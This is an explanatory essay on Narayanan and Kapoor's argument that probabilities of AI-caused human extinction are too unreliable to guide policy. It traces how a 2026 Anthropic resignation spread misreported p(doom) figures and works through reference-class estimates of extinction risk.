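# The argument that AI extinction probabilities are too unreliable for policy

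## The essay, its authors and its central claim

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in late July 2024 and reposted it in October 2026. Researchers, company executives and forecasters often estimate the probability that artificial intelligence will wipe out humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no method produces estimates reliable enough for governments to act on, and that the estimates mislead people because they look more scientific than they are. When they reposted the essay, they said that talk of p(doom), the common shorthand for this probability, was driving public debate to an unprecedented degree.

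They had some grounds for saying so. In September a researcher had resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and a senior colleague had put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the columnist Tim Harford (2026) called the term "suddenly mainstream".

The essay predates that burst of attention, and its main data come from a forecasting tournament held in late 2022. AI has improved enormously since then, but that alone does not make the argument outdated, because it mainly concerns the kind of evidence behind a forecast, not how capable AI is. The argument would be outdated if someone had since found past cases that resemble an AI catastrophe, a trustworthy model of one, or a way to tell good forecasters of catastrophe from bad ones. Narayanan and Kapoor said in 2024 that this could happen in theory but that they did not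 expect it.

### The authors and their newsletter

Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton University and directs its Center for Information Technology Policy. He was the guest on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) in the same month as the repost. Kapoor was a PhD candidate in computer science at Princeton in May 2026, when Derek Thompson introduced the pair to his readers in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Their book *AI Snake Oil* came out in 2024. Audrey Watters calls it a bestseller in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), a talk critical of their later work. The p(doom) essay appeared in a newsletter that had the same name as the book.

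On 9 September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter from *AI Snake Oil* to *AI as Normal Technology*, after their long essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute that April. In it, they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, and reject the picture of it as something close to a separate species. The essay gave them a much larger audience. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained that it had become the most influential thing either of them had done. They took this as a signal to write more about AI's medium-term future and less about its present and near-term effects, the newsletter's previous focus. They planned a book on the framework for 2027.

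Despite the name, Kapoor and Narayanan do not regard AI as a modest technology, and reading them that way would also distort the 2024 essay. In November 2026 they founded STABL, a non-profit research organisation, with Rishi Bommasani, and the three wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). In his July keynote to a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, for instance through AI that improves itself.

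The case against p(doom) does not depend on the authors' wider view. Someone could expect AI to transform every institution within five years and still think nobody can defend a figure for the probability of extinction. The wider view matters more for the authors' advice on what governments should do instead.

### What a p(doom) figure measures

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most accounts would include a world in which people survive but machines permanently hold all the power. Writers often mean something narrower. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he will use "x-risk" only for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor use "x-risk" and "extinction" interchangeably, although most of their figures concern extinction.

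P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a disaster such as human extinction, but writers define the disaster differently. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defines P(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction. Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses it for an AI-induced "catastrophe or apocalypse", which could be far less severe than extinction. Others speak of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what would be similarly bad. Permanent enslavement is one possible answer, but a speaker who doesn't give an answer hasn't said which outcomes the probability covers.

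The estimates also cover different time spans. Several well-known ones appear below, as quoted in Alex Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026), *The Problem* by Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

| Speaker | Estimate | Outcome | Time span | Quoted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | AI kills all humans | ten years | Wennerberg |
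| Buck Shlegeris, AI safety researcher | "maybe 20%" | AI stops people going about life normally, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war | one year | Wennerberg |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | Bensinger and colleagues |
| Geoffrey Hinton, April 2024 | above 50% | "the existential threat" | not stated | Bensinger and colleagues |
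| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome | not stated | Axios |

Shlegeris gives a higher number than Hubinger, but the quotations do not show that he is the more pessimistic of the two, because their probabilities are for different events. Shlegeris's outcome could happen in the middle of a war, with nearly everyone still alive. Nothing need go wrong in the first year for Hubinger's, which could happen in the ninth. Either event could happen without the other, so neither probability sets a limit on the other, and the two researchers might agree completely about extinction.

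Hinton's two figures are odder because they come from one man. He may have changed his mind between them, or he may have used "the existential threat" to mean something wider than the death of everyone, with no deadline. The quotations are not enough to tell. According to Axios, Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

Some forecasts are also conditional, which adds to the confusion. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, say that extinction is the expected outcome *if* researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes a similarly conditional statement by Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026. He expects that without more robust alignment, meaning better ways of making AI systems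 pursue the goals people intend, humanity will permanently lose control of a superintelligence, and in that case "most people could die". A single p(doom) would have to merge his expectation of disempowerment with the possibility of mass death. Deriving an unconditional probability from either statement would also require an estimate of the chance that anybody builds such a system under those conditions, on which people disagree just as much.

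People can agree on a probability of AI extinction and still disagree about whether it is optimistic. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once said her p(doom) was 15% and presented this as a sign of techno-optimism. Narayanan and Kapoor report that experts were bewildered. They add that 15% is about a thousand times what they would comfortably call techno-optimist, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%. They do not present this threshold as an estimate of the risk.

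Loose definitions explain only some of the scatter in public figures, because estimates also differ when everybody answers the same question. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated, among other things, the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-run political and economic questions; the term comes from the research of Philip Tetlock, who helped to organise the tournament. The median AI expert said 3% and the median superforecaster 0.38%, roughly an eightfold difference. Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind this kind of disagreement, where people are forecasting the same outcome by the same date.

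### The argument in outline

The authors begin by imagining two people who announce an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. Nobody would take the figure seriously without asking for the evidence, but they think people forget to ask when the subject is AI. Most probabilities people see in daily life come from some grounded procedure, so a number given without one seems credible too. The authors concede that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, it may be too late to act. But governments have to set priorities and cannot prepare for every disaster that somebody can describe.

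In the main body of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue by elimination. They say that a forecaster has only three known ways to try to convince a sceptic of a probability, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

- **Past cases.** An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. For extinction caused by AI, the authors say, no set of past events is similar enough.
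- **A model.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because physics links the size of an impact to its frequency and its effects. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI technology, and the governance of it, will develop.
- **Judgement backed by a track record.** A forecaster who cannot show the reasoning may still ask for trust on the strength of earlier successes. The authors answer that success on ordinary questions does not carry over to an event this unusual, and that no realistic number of scored forecasts would reveal whether someone habitually overstates very rare dangers.

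To apply this to government, the authors rely on a principle from political philosophy that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who acts on a forecast must therefore be able to explain it to those who lose out. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, so that anyone can download and modify them. Companies and users who benefit from open models would have to give them up because of a speculative danger, and they could fairly ask where the probability came from.

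The authors do not name a threshold at which a forecast becomes too unreliable for policy, and they say that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, since no forecast has a uniquely correct one. Their comparisons give a rough idea. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% with the choice of data, which is good enough for an insurance company. In the XPT, the estimates of a relatively worried AI expert (at the 75th percentile) and a relatively unworried superforecaster (at the 25th) differed by a factor of at least 100. Governments regularly act on forecasts of wars, epidemics and financial crises whose reliability falls between these two cases, and the essay gives little help in deciding which of them are reliable enough to use.

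Narayanan and Kapoor's argument by elimination is open to challenge, as they partly acknowledge. The asteroid estimate, their example of a good one, combines past cases with a model, since astronomers extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to large ones that nobody has seen. A forecaster of AI risk might likewise combine several weak kinds of evidence, none of which would persuade a sceptic alone. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that judgement cannot add support that the evidence lacks, and that they looked for quantitative models in the written rationales from the XPT and found speculation. That reply concerns what forecasters have produced so far and leaves open what a careful combination could achieve, so the case has to be made separately for each way of reaching an estimate.

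### What the authors do not claim

The authors confine their conclusion to existential risk from AI, but critics have sometimes read it more broadly. An early reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, summarises the thesis as a claim that forecasts of long-run, unique or rare events should not inform policy unless the system is purely physical. This reading is understandable because several of the essay's arguments would apply equally well to, say, an engineered pandemic.

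Narayanan and Kapoor accept in principle that a probability can be given to something that can happen only once, and say they largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander's defense of the practice. They object on empirical grounds to these particular forecasts, which they consider extremely unreliable and unjustified. They have no objection to forecasting AI risk as an academic activity, accept that companies and other private decision makers may find it useful, and do not ask forecasters to stop publishing. They do ask forecasters to explain clearly the process and evidence behind each forecast. They praise the XPT for its transparency about this but decline to take its numbers too seriously. They say policymakers should ignore surveys that merely collect researchers' guesses and report the aggregate.

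They also see a place in AI policy for forecasts on questions that events will settle soon enough, such as how AI will perform on a well-chosen test or affect the labour market. A forecaster can build a relevant record on such questions.

The essay does not establish that the risk is small, either, since poor evidence for 10% is not evidence for 0.01%. The authors suspect that published estimates are too high, and they give reasons. They also mention reasons why estimates might be too low, but call these less persuasive and set them aside as out of scope, on the ground that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. That rule is defensible in a debate about restrictions, but it cannot show how large the risk is.

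Last, they still want governments to act, and they favour policies that make sense across a range of possible risk levels and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase existential risk. Their argument about probabilities cannot support that claim, which is itself a forecast about the same unprecedented event. The claim needs separate support, which the authors promised in 2024 for a later essay.

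## How extinction percentages spread in autumn 2026 and changed in the retelling

On the evening of 8 September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He had worked on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text, at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. Coxon wrote that both companies were racing towards a superintelligence that could improve itself and that neither was acting responsibly. He also wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he did not give a probability for this or any other claim. He thought preventing a global race might take costly measures, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

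The number came from Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He replied that Coxon was right and that people at the company sincerely thought the technology might kill everyone. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote, in a post reproduced in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. His worry was about future systems, and Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (2026) reported that Hubinger considered the current risks low. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising very capable models, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that senior employees were generally more worried than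 junior ones.

Coxon's post had over 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In *I Agree With Jacob*, the software blogger paddo (2026) put the count at 169 million on 13 September. Some of this reach came from preparation. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal before he posted, and that Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster of AI catastrophe, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert calls this opportunistic media coordination and thinks nobody involved knew how far the post would spread.

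Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's reply for either a blunder or fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Hubinger still worked there, but Coxon had little to gain from a higher share price because, he told Axios, he had left two months before any of his equity vested.

Journalists then repeated other insiders' earlier estimates. Axios cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction, Elon Musk's of as much as 20%, and Dario Amodei's of a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". New estimates also appeared. In late October, Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reported that Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. Buck Shlegeris's estimate of 20% for a single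 year followed in November.

### The laundering charge

The subtitle of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* is "How speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". Narayanan and Kapoor mean that an expert turns a strong but vague sense that AI is dangerous into a percentage. A policymaker, who has no practised feel for what a small chance of an enormous harm should mean, then turns the percentage back into a vague sense of danger or safety. In their view, this process adds no information but makes the feeling seem as authoritative as a measurement.

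The essay's example of the second translation is Lina Khan's 15%, which she offered as a sign of optimism. In September 2026, Hubinger's estimate of at least 10% within ten years helped to set off what Axios called an online panic. The essay gives no deadline for Khan's figure. That difference could explain why the reactions were so unlike each other, but it probably doesn't.

Narayanan and Kapoor could accept such numbers if they only signaled that some experts are worried. But they doubt that numbers are much use even for that, because people interpret them so differently, and they would prefer plain words. They call the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023 "admirably blunt", though they strongly disagree with it. In that single sentence, which included no probability, hundreds of researchers and executives declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global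 priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

### What happened to Hubinger's ten per cent

The decade in Hubinger's post ends in September 2036. Within days, several writers had moved the deadline to 2030.

That date most likely comes from Coxon's phrase "by the end of the decade", which reporters placed next to Hubinger's number. SiliconANGLE quoted Coxon's sentence, wrote that Hubinger had "reaffirmed" the point, and then quoted Hubinger giving a different time span. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also presented his reply as being about Coxon's scenario. Hubinger contributed to the confusion by opening with "Jacob is correct here", and a quick reader could easily mistake the two claims for one.

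Three pieces show the merged claim in print:

- On 10 September the website Auton AI News ran an article by Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*. The headline has the wrong speaker and the wrong deadline, and "more than" has gone. Chen's own summary, directly underneath, correctly gives the figure to Hubinger and the span as the next decade.
- Shendruk quoted Hubinger's post word for word on 16 September and a few lines later restated it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". She made the slip in an article urging readers to be more careful with this very number.
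- On 21 September came The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), an opinion column about whether to invest in a pension. The line beneath the headline put the odds of humans still existing by 2030 at almost 90%.

The change of date matters a good deal. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030, and a 10% chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22% over ten years. Hubinger may think that most of the danger falls in the next few years, which would make the gap smaller, but he doesn't say so in his post.

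Maxwell changed "more than 10%" to 10% and added that this was the chance "without proper safeguards". That phrase makes the forecast conditional on nobody trying to prevent the disaster, a condition Hubinger did not state in the post. Newsradio 600 KOGO's headline, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could 'Kill All Humans' Soon* (2026), had no number or date.

Many outlets reported the percentages accurately. Tom's Hardware's headline, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, was accurate, and so was the BBC report that readers found through Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026). A handful of examples can show how easily the mistakes happened, but not how common they were.

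The older figures had changed more. Axios gives Hinton's 10–20% as the chance of extinction, while Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) gives the same range as the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe. InternetUA's *Усі загинуть* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on a Business Insider article, gives Hinton's figure as 10% within a decade, though Axios mentions no time span. Amodei's figure was originally the chance of things going very badly, but Shendruk lists him at 10–25% in a table of p(doom)s, defining p(doom) as the probability of human extinction.

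The laundering charge fits the first translation only loosely. Hubinger turned a judgement into a number and showed no method, but he wrote "I personally think" and gave a lower bound, so he was hardly pretending to be precise. Some of the false precision came from the people who dropped his "more than". His job title probably gave the figure more authority than the arithmetic did.

The second translation fits better, although people did not always react with fear. Axios suggests that people inside a lab may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear something like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. In *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026) imagines a cheap new form of nuclear power with a 10% chance of killing everybody within 50 years. He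 thinks most people would hold off, yet similar claims about AI have entered normal debate with far less alarm than one would expect. Tom's Hardware ran an accurate headline, but the text below it jokingly compared the odds of extinction to the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs. People can react to the same 10% in very different ways, just as Khan could respond to 15% with optimism.

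Giving a number still has an advantage. Anyone can check the retellings against Hubinger's post, because he specified an outcome, a time span and a minimum probability. Coxon's phrase "could kill us all" contains no probability to misreport, and it is compatible with both one chance in two and one in a million. Plain words like these avoid false precision by leaving out how likely the speaker thinks the event is, which is what a government would most want to know.

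### Critics and supporters of saying it aloud

The critics who wrote that month had different complaints. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", backed by the speaker's reputation instead of data, and says that averaging many baseless numbers produces one baseless number. She also thinks that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as deepfake scams, and from the companies that profit.

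In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026), an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, agrees about the evidence. He also argues that journalists and other non-technical people hear "10%" from an "alignment science lead" and assume an expert has estimated it, although no field has a record of predicting such events. He points out that Hubinger left college in 2019 and that neither Hubinger nor Coxon has ten years of professional experience. That alone does not discredit the estimate, since Hinton has decades of experience and has given a similar one. Gold advises worried researchers to explain publicly how things could go wrong and leave out the percentage. Coxon had done roughly that, but within two days a headline attributed a percentage to him.

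In *P(doom)*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) is less interested in the extinction probability than in what people do with it. He does not expect extinction even if nobody slows down. He worries about what AI does to people, and about two American companies holding a technology they built largely on public data. Amodei had just called for the leading labs to pace their work, and Ronacher objected that the argument from danger would let those few companies decide who may use the technology and how. He would prefer models that anyone can download. Narayanan and Kapoor use a similar conflict over open models as their example of a restriction with serious downsides.

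Lambert thinks complete extinction is too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he does see a need to discuss AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. He credits Hubinger with naming the outcome clearly, when many people use "existential risk" to mean different things. He fears the episode will push opinion to the extremes, with one camp expecting extinction and the other dismissing every safety measure as mass delusion.

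Other critics objected less to the estimate than to how it was delivered. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport found the replies from Coxon's colleagues more shocking than the resignation. Wennerberg thought Hubinger sounded as if he were sharing a fun little fact about his workplace.

Those who welcomed the episode mostly valued its candour. Coxon had complained that senior people soften their language for the press and admit their fear in private, and some writers who had long expected a catastrophe were relieved to hear others finally say so in public. Axios called the warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", but said that members of Congress and federal officials still needed to know that the people building AI saw catastrophe as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept most of that, because it is useful for a legislator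 to know that AI's builders are frightened, even if the legislator doesn't believe the 10% figure.

### Whether the wave was unprecedented

Narayanan and Kapoor called the wave unprecedented in October, and the best evidence for this is Lichtenberg's comparison of resignations. Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a similar complaint about safety, his post drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached about a million in 48 hours. Politicians also reacted faster. Within roughly two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", Senator Bernie Sanders was working on legislation to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty.

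The count of views also became a count of people in the retelling. The summary above the Associated Press report in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) described the posts as "seen by 100 million people", though one person can account for many views. Still, a gap of at least sixteenfold on the same platform is too large for repeat views to explain.

The bigger difficulty is that the post with the record audience contained no probability, so its reach shows how far the warning spread but not how much p(doom) had to do with it. Axios thought the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed it, but his post contained both the percentage and the plain sentence about killing all humans, and there is no way to tell which had that effect.

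The comparison with 2023 is harder to make because Lichtenberg gives no audience figure or count of coverage for the Center for AI Safety's statement. The polls he cites are from 2026 and concern data centres. In one, 64% of respondents did not think it was good to build them rapidly. The polls help explain why the public was receptive to a warning about AI companies, but they do not measure whether more people feared extinction than in 2023.

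The claims made in 2026 had plenty of precedent, but they reached a larger audience and drew a faster response. Hinton had left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risk, and by that December The New York Times, as Shendruk recalls, was calling p(doom) a "morbid new statistic" sweeping Silicon Valley. Axios wrote that "unprecedented" would be an understatement for companies warning that their own products might destroy humanity, but Sam Altman and Amodei had both signed the 2023 statement. The British government hosted an international summit on AI safety in November of that year.

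Lichtenberg warns against reading much into that size. He describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's reach does not make him more credible than Leike or Hinton.

It is also unclear how deep the reaction went. *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now* (Robbins, 2026), published less than two weeks after the resignation, argued that elites were obsessed with the end of the world while most people had bigger problems. Wennerberg had a small piece of evidence for this. At a talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, he asked why people who fear extinction and people who protest against data centres seem so disconnected, and the audience laughed.

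## Estimates drawn from past cases

The insurance company in Narayanan and Kapoor's example starts by counting accidents. If a city has 100,000 insured drivers and 4,000 of them had an accident last year, the company forecasts a 4% chance of an accident for any driver in the city it knows nothing else about. If it learns that the driver is 19 and owns a sports car, it can instead use the accident rate among young sports car owners, which may be 9%.

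Both counts are correct, and the driver belongs to both groups and to countless others, such as people who moved house in May. The records don't show which group to use, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. A narrower group resembles the driver more closely but contains fewer cases, and in a group of 20, one more accident raises the frequency by five percentage points. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the choice comes down to the analyst's intuition. Insurers can accept this because the sensible choices give similar answers and next year's claims will show which choice worked.

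Narayanan and Kapoor place forecasts on a spectrum according to how closely the process behind the new event resembles the process behind past ones. Coin tosses are at the reliable end, car accidents come next, and geopolitical events are much further along. Tetlock, the forecasting researcher, has defended the use of past cases even for geopolitical events. A Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 because no country had ever left the currency. In a passage they quote, Tetlock says it could also be classed as a failed negotiation, a state's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced currency conversion. A forecaster can look up how often each of these happens, check how closely the rates agree, and then adjust for what was special about Greece. Tetlock extends this defence to the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019)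 add that beliefs about one-off events of this kind already underlie policy decisions.

Narayanan and Kapoor place extinction by AI beyond the far end of this spectrum. People have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes for it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the forecast depends mainly on whether anybody will build a superintelligent AI and whether people would then lose control of it, and that none of these cases helps answer either question. They accept that people can draw qualitative lessons from history, but not that they can derive a number from it that could justify a policy.

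Critics are clearly right that extinct animals are no guide to whether anybody will build an AI more capable than humans. Their objection is less decisive for loss of control. People who fear it often argue from what happened to other species when a more capable one arrived, and there is a historical record of that. One way to test how much the record helps is to compare the estimates produced by using different reference classes.

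### Three classes worked through

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) collects published estimates of how often mammal species die out naturally. These range from 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years (a thousand species followed for a thousand years make a million species-years). If a species faces the same risk every year, and that risk is this small, its chance of extinction over a century is about 100 times the yearly risk, or between 0.0002% and 0.018%.

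The estimate depends heavily on whether it uses only natural extinctions. According to *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, 80 mammal species have disappeared since 1500, and about 5,700 are still alive. That is a loss of roughly 0.3% per century, about 15 times the highest natural estimate. A forecaster who thinks of AI as a new dominant species would use the rate since 1500, while one who thinks of it as another hazard like volcanoes would use the natural rate.

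**General-purpose technologies.** Humanity has survived fire, writing, steam, electricity and the rest, so the observed frequency of extinction is zero. Nobody would conclude that the next technology is perfectly safe, and Laplace's rule of succession is the classic way to avoid that conclusion. If an event has happened s times in n trials, the rule gives the chance that it happens next time as

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

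The formula assumes that, before any cases are seen, every underlying frequency between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In effect, it adds two imaginary cases to the record, one with the event and one without. The result depends on how many general-purpose technologies there have been, and there is no agreed list. If there have been 25, the formula gives a 1/27, or 3.7%, chance of extinction from the next one. With ten the chance is 8.3%, and with 100 it is 1%.

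Much of that result comes from the imaginary cases. With no technologies on the list, the rule gives 50%. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023), a collection of reference classes for the risk from superhuman AI, uses a different starting assumption, which in effect adds half an imaginary case of each kind. For 25 technologies, this would give 1.9%. The paper's own lists of threatening inventions produce figures from 0.61% to 6.33% over fifty years.

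The choice of what to count as a trial matters even more. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If each century is a trial, Laplace's rule puts the chance of extinction in the next one at 1/2,002, or 0.05%. The same rule, applied to the same fact that humanity has never died out, now gives an answer about 70 times smaller.

**Hominins.** Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives, some of which disappeared as *Homo sapiens* spread. In the discussion under the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff guessed that our species caused the extinction of perhaps one of about 18 species in the genus *Homo*, the Neanderthals, a frequency of 5.6%. Freitas-Groff thought climate change was the better-supported cause of most of these extinctions and did not count species that merged with ours by interbreeding. Freitas-Groff left the figure out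 of the report because it was too unclear.

The figure of one displacement among 18 species becomes a forecast for this century only if somebody builds an AI that outclasses people roughly as *Homo sapiens* outclassed its relatives, and if displacement then happens much faster than it did in the Stone Age. If displacement instead takes 5,000 years at a constant rate, the figure falls to about 0.1% per century. It can also rise, because many of the 18 species may never have met *Homo sapiens*. If only five did, one displacement gives a rate of 20%.

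| Reference class | Record used | Main assumption | Chance per century | With other choices above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammal species | up to 1.8 natural extinctions per million species-years | AI is no worse than natural hazards | 0.018% | 0.0002% to 0.3% |
| General-purpose technologies | no extinctions in 25 (assumed count) | AI is one more case, with its effects inside the century | 3.7% | 1% to 8.3% |
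| Hominin displacement | 1 of about 18 species | superhuman AI arrives and acts inside the century | 5.6% | 0.1% to 20% |

The figures in the fourth column differ by a factor of about 300, more than the hundredfold gap between the relatively worried AI experts and the relatively unworried superforecasters in the XPT. With the other choices, the estimates range from 0.0002% to 20%, a factor of nearly 90,000. By comparison, Narayanan and Kapoor discussed a variation of 20% for car accidents.

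Some of the spread arises because the classes measure different things. Natural extinction rates cover dangers such as asteroids, volcanoes and disease, but not those people have created, such as nuclear weapons and AI. The hominin figure assumes that superhuman AI will arrive, so someone who thinks that has an even chance of happening would halve it. But halving 5.6% does little to close a 300-fold gap, and Narayanan and Kapoor say there is no reference class for the chance of arrival.

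### How much a clean record proves

The technology estimate relies on humanity having survived every technology so far. But nobody could have observed the opposite, because extinction would have left no one to observe it.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that this selection effect makes people underestimate the most destructive risks. In their example, an enormous volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. People are therefore alive to study the rocks on 550 planets, and they find evidence of an eruption on only 50, or 9%. The true chance was 5.5 times as high. If nobody ever survived an eruption, no inhabited planet would show evidence of one. Tegmark and Bostrom, in *How unlikely is a doomsday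 catastrophe?*, had applied similar reasoning to events that destroy whole planets.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this worry. They had calculated from the 200,000-year survival of *Homo sapiens* that the yearly risk of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000, or about 0.1% per century. They then modelled the time a species needs before it can study its own past. In their simplest model, this upper limit rises by less than a factor of two, however slowly species usually develop that ability. This is because the few species that develop science where extinction is common must have done so quickly, so they look back on a short history. A long history therefore remains good evidence of low risk unless science takes close to 200,000 years to develop and almost never arrives sooner, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find implausible.

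Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, goes further and argues that there is no bias to correct. In the planet example, if the dangerous planets go through ten periods of a million years instead of one, only two or three of them still have inhabitants at the end, while 1,000 planets that never have such eruptions all do. People who find themselves alive after ten million years therefore have excellent reason to think that their planet is safe. According to Thomas, this evidence cancels the underestimate. He also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened on Earth. The Martian can infer a low risk from the long survival of life on Earth, and a human looking at the same history has the same evidence.

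A commenter on the forum post by Rose (2024) that shared the paper *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* worked through a smaller case, in which someone thinks the yearly risk of extinction is equally likely to be one in two or one in ten. After a year of survival, the probability of the higher risk falls from 50% to 36%, as it would if the danger were rain instead of extinction. Other participants concluded that some selection effect could remain, but only under unusual rules about which observers to count.

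Thomas's argument seems stronger, so the selection effect is a poor reason to disregard humanity's record. But the record has two simpler weaknesses as evidence about AI. First, the record of new technologies is short. If each of 25 technologies had carried a 10% chance of extinction, humanity would still have survived them all about 7% of the time, which is too often to rule out a 10% risk by the usual statistical standards. Second, the longer part of the record covers only old dangers. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say their limit does not apply to risks our ancestors never faced. They give the example of the Cuban missile crisis, which President Kennedy thought had between a one in three and an even chance of leading to nuclear war. If just one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes.

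### Combining weak classes

Tetlock combined several imperfect reference classes for Greece. Freitas-Groff did the same for AI on a larger scale, adding government and corporate power, product recalls and incidents with existing AI systems to the classes above. Different ways of combining the classes put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6.

Critics call this exercise "reference-class tennis" because each side puts forward the class it favours. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. The highest numbers come from what humans did to other animals. About half of all species of very large animals died out shortly after people arrived. On its own, that suggests a 50% chance of extinction for a species that meets a much cleverer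 one. But other great apes are clever too, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows they have caused no extinctions. Averaging over the eight living species of great ape lowers the figure to 6%, and averaging over some 450 species of primate lowers it to 0.1%. The comparison therefore supports a p(doom) of 50% only if humans belong in a separate class from other primates.

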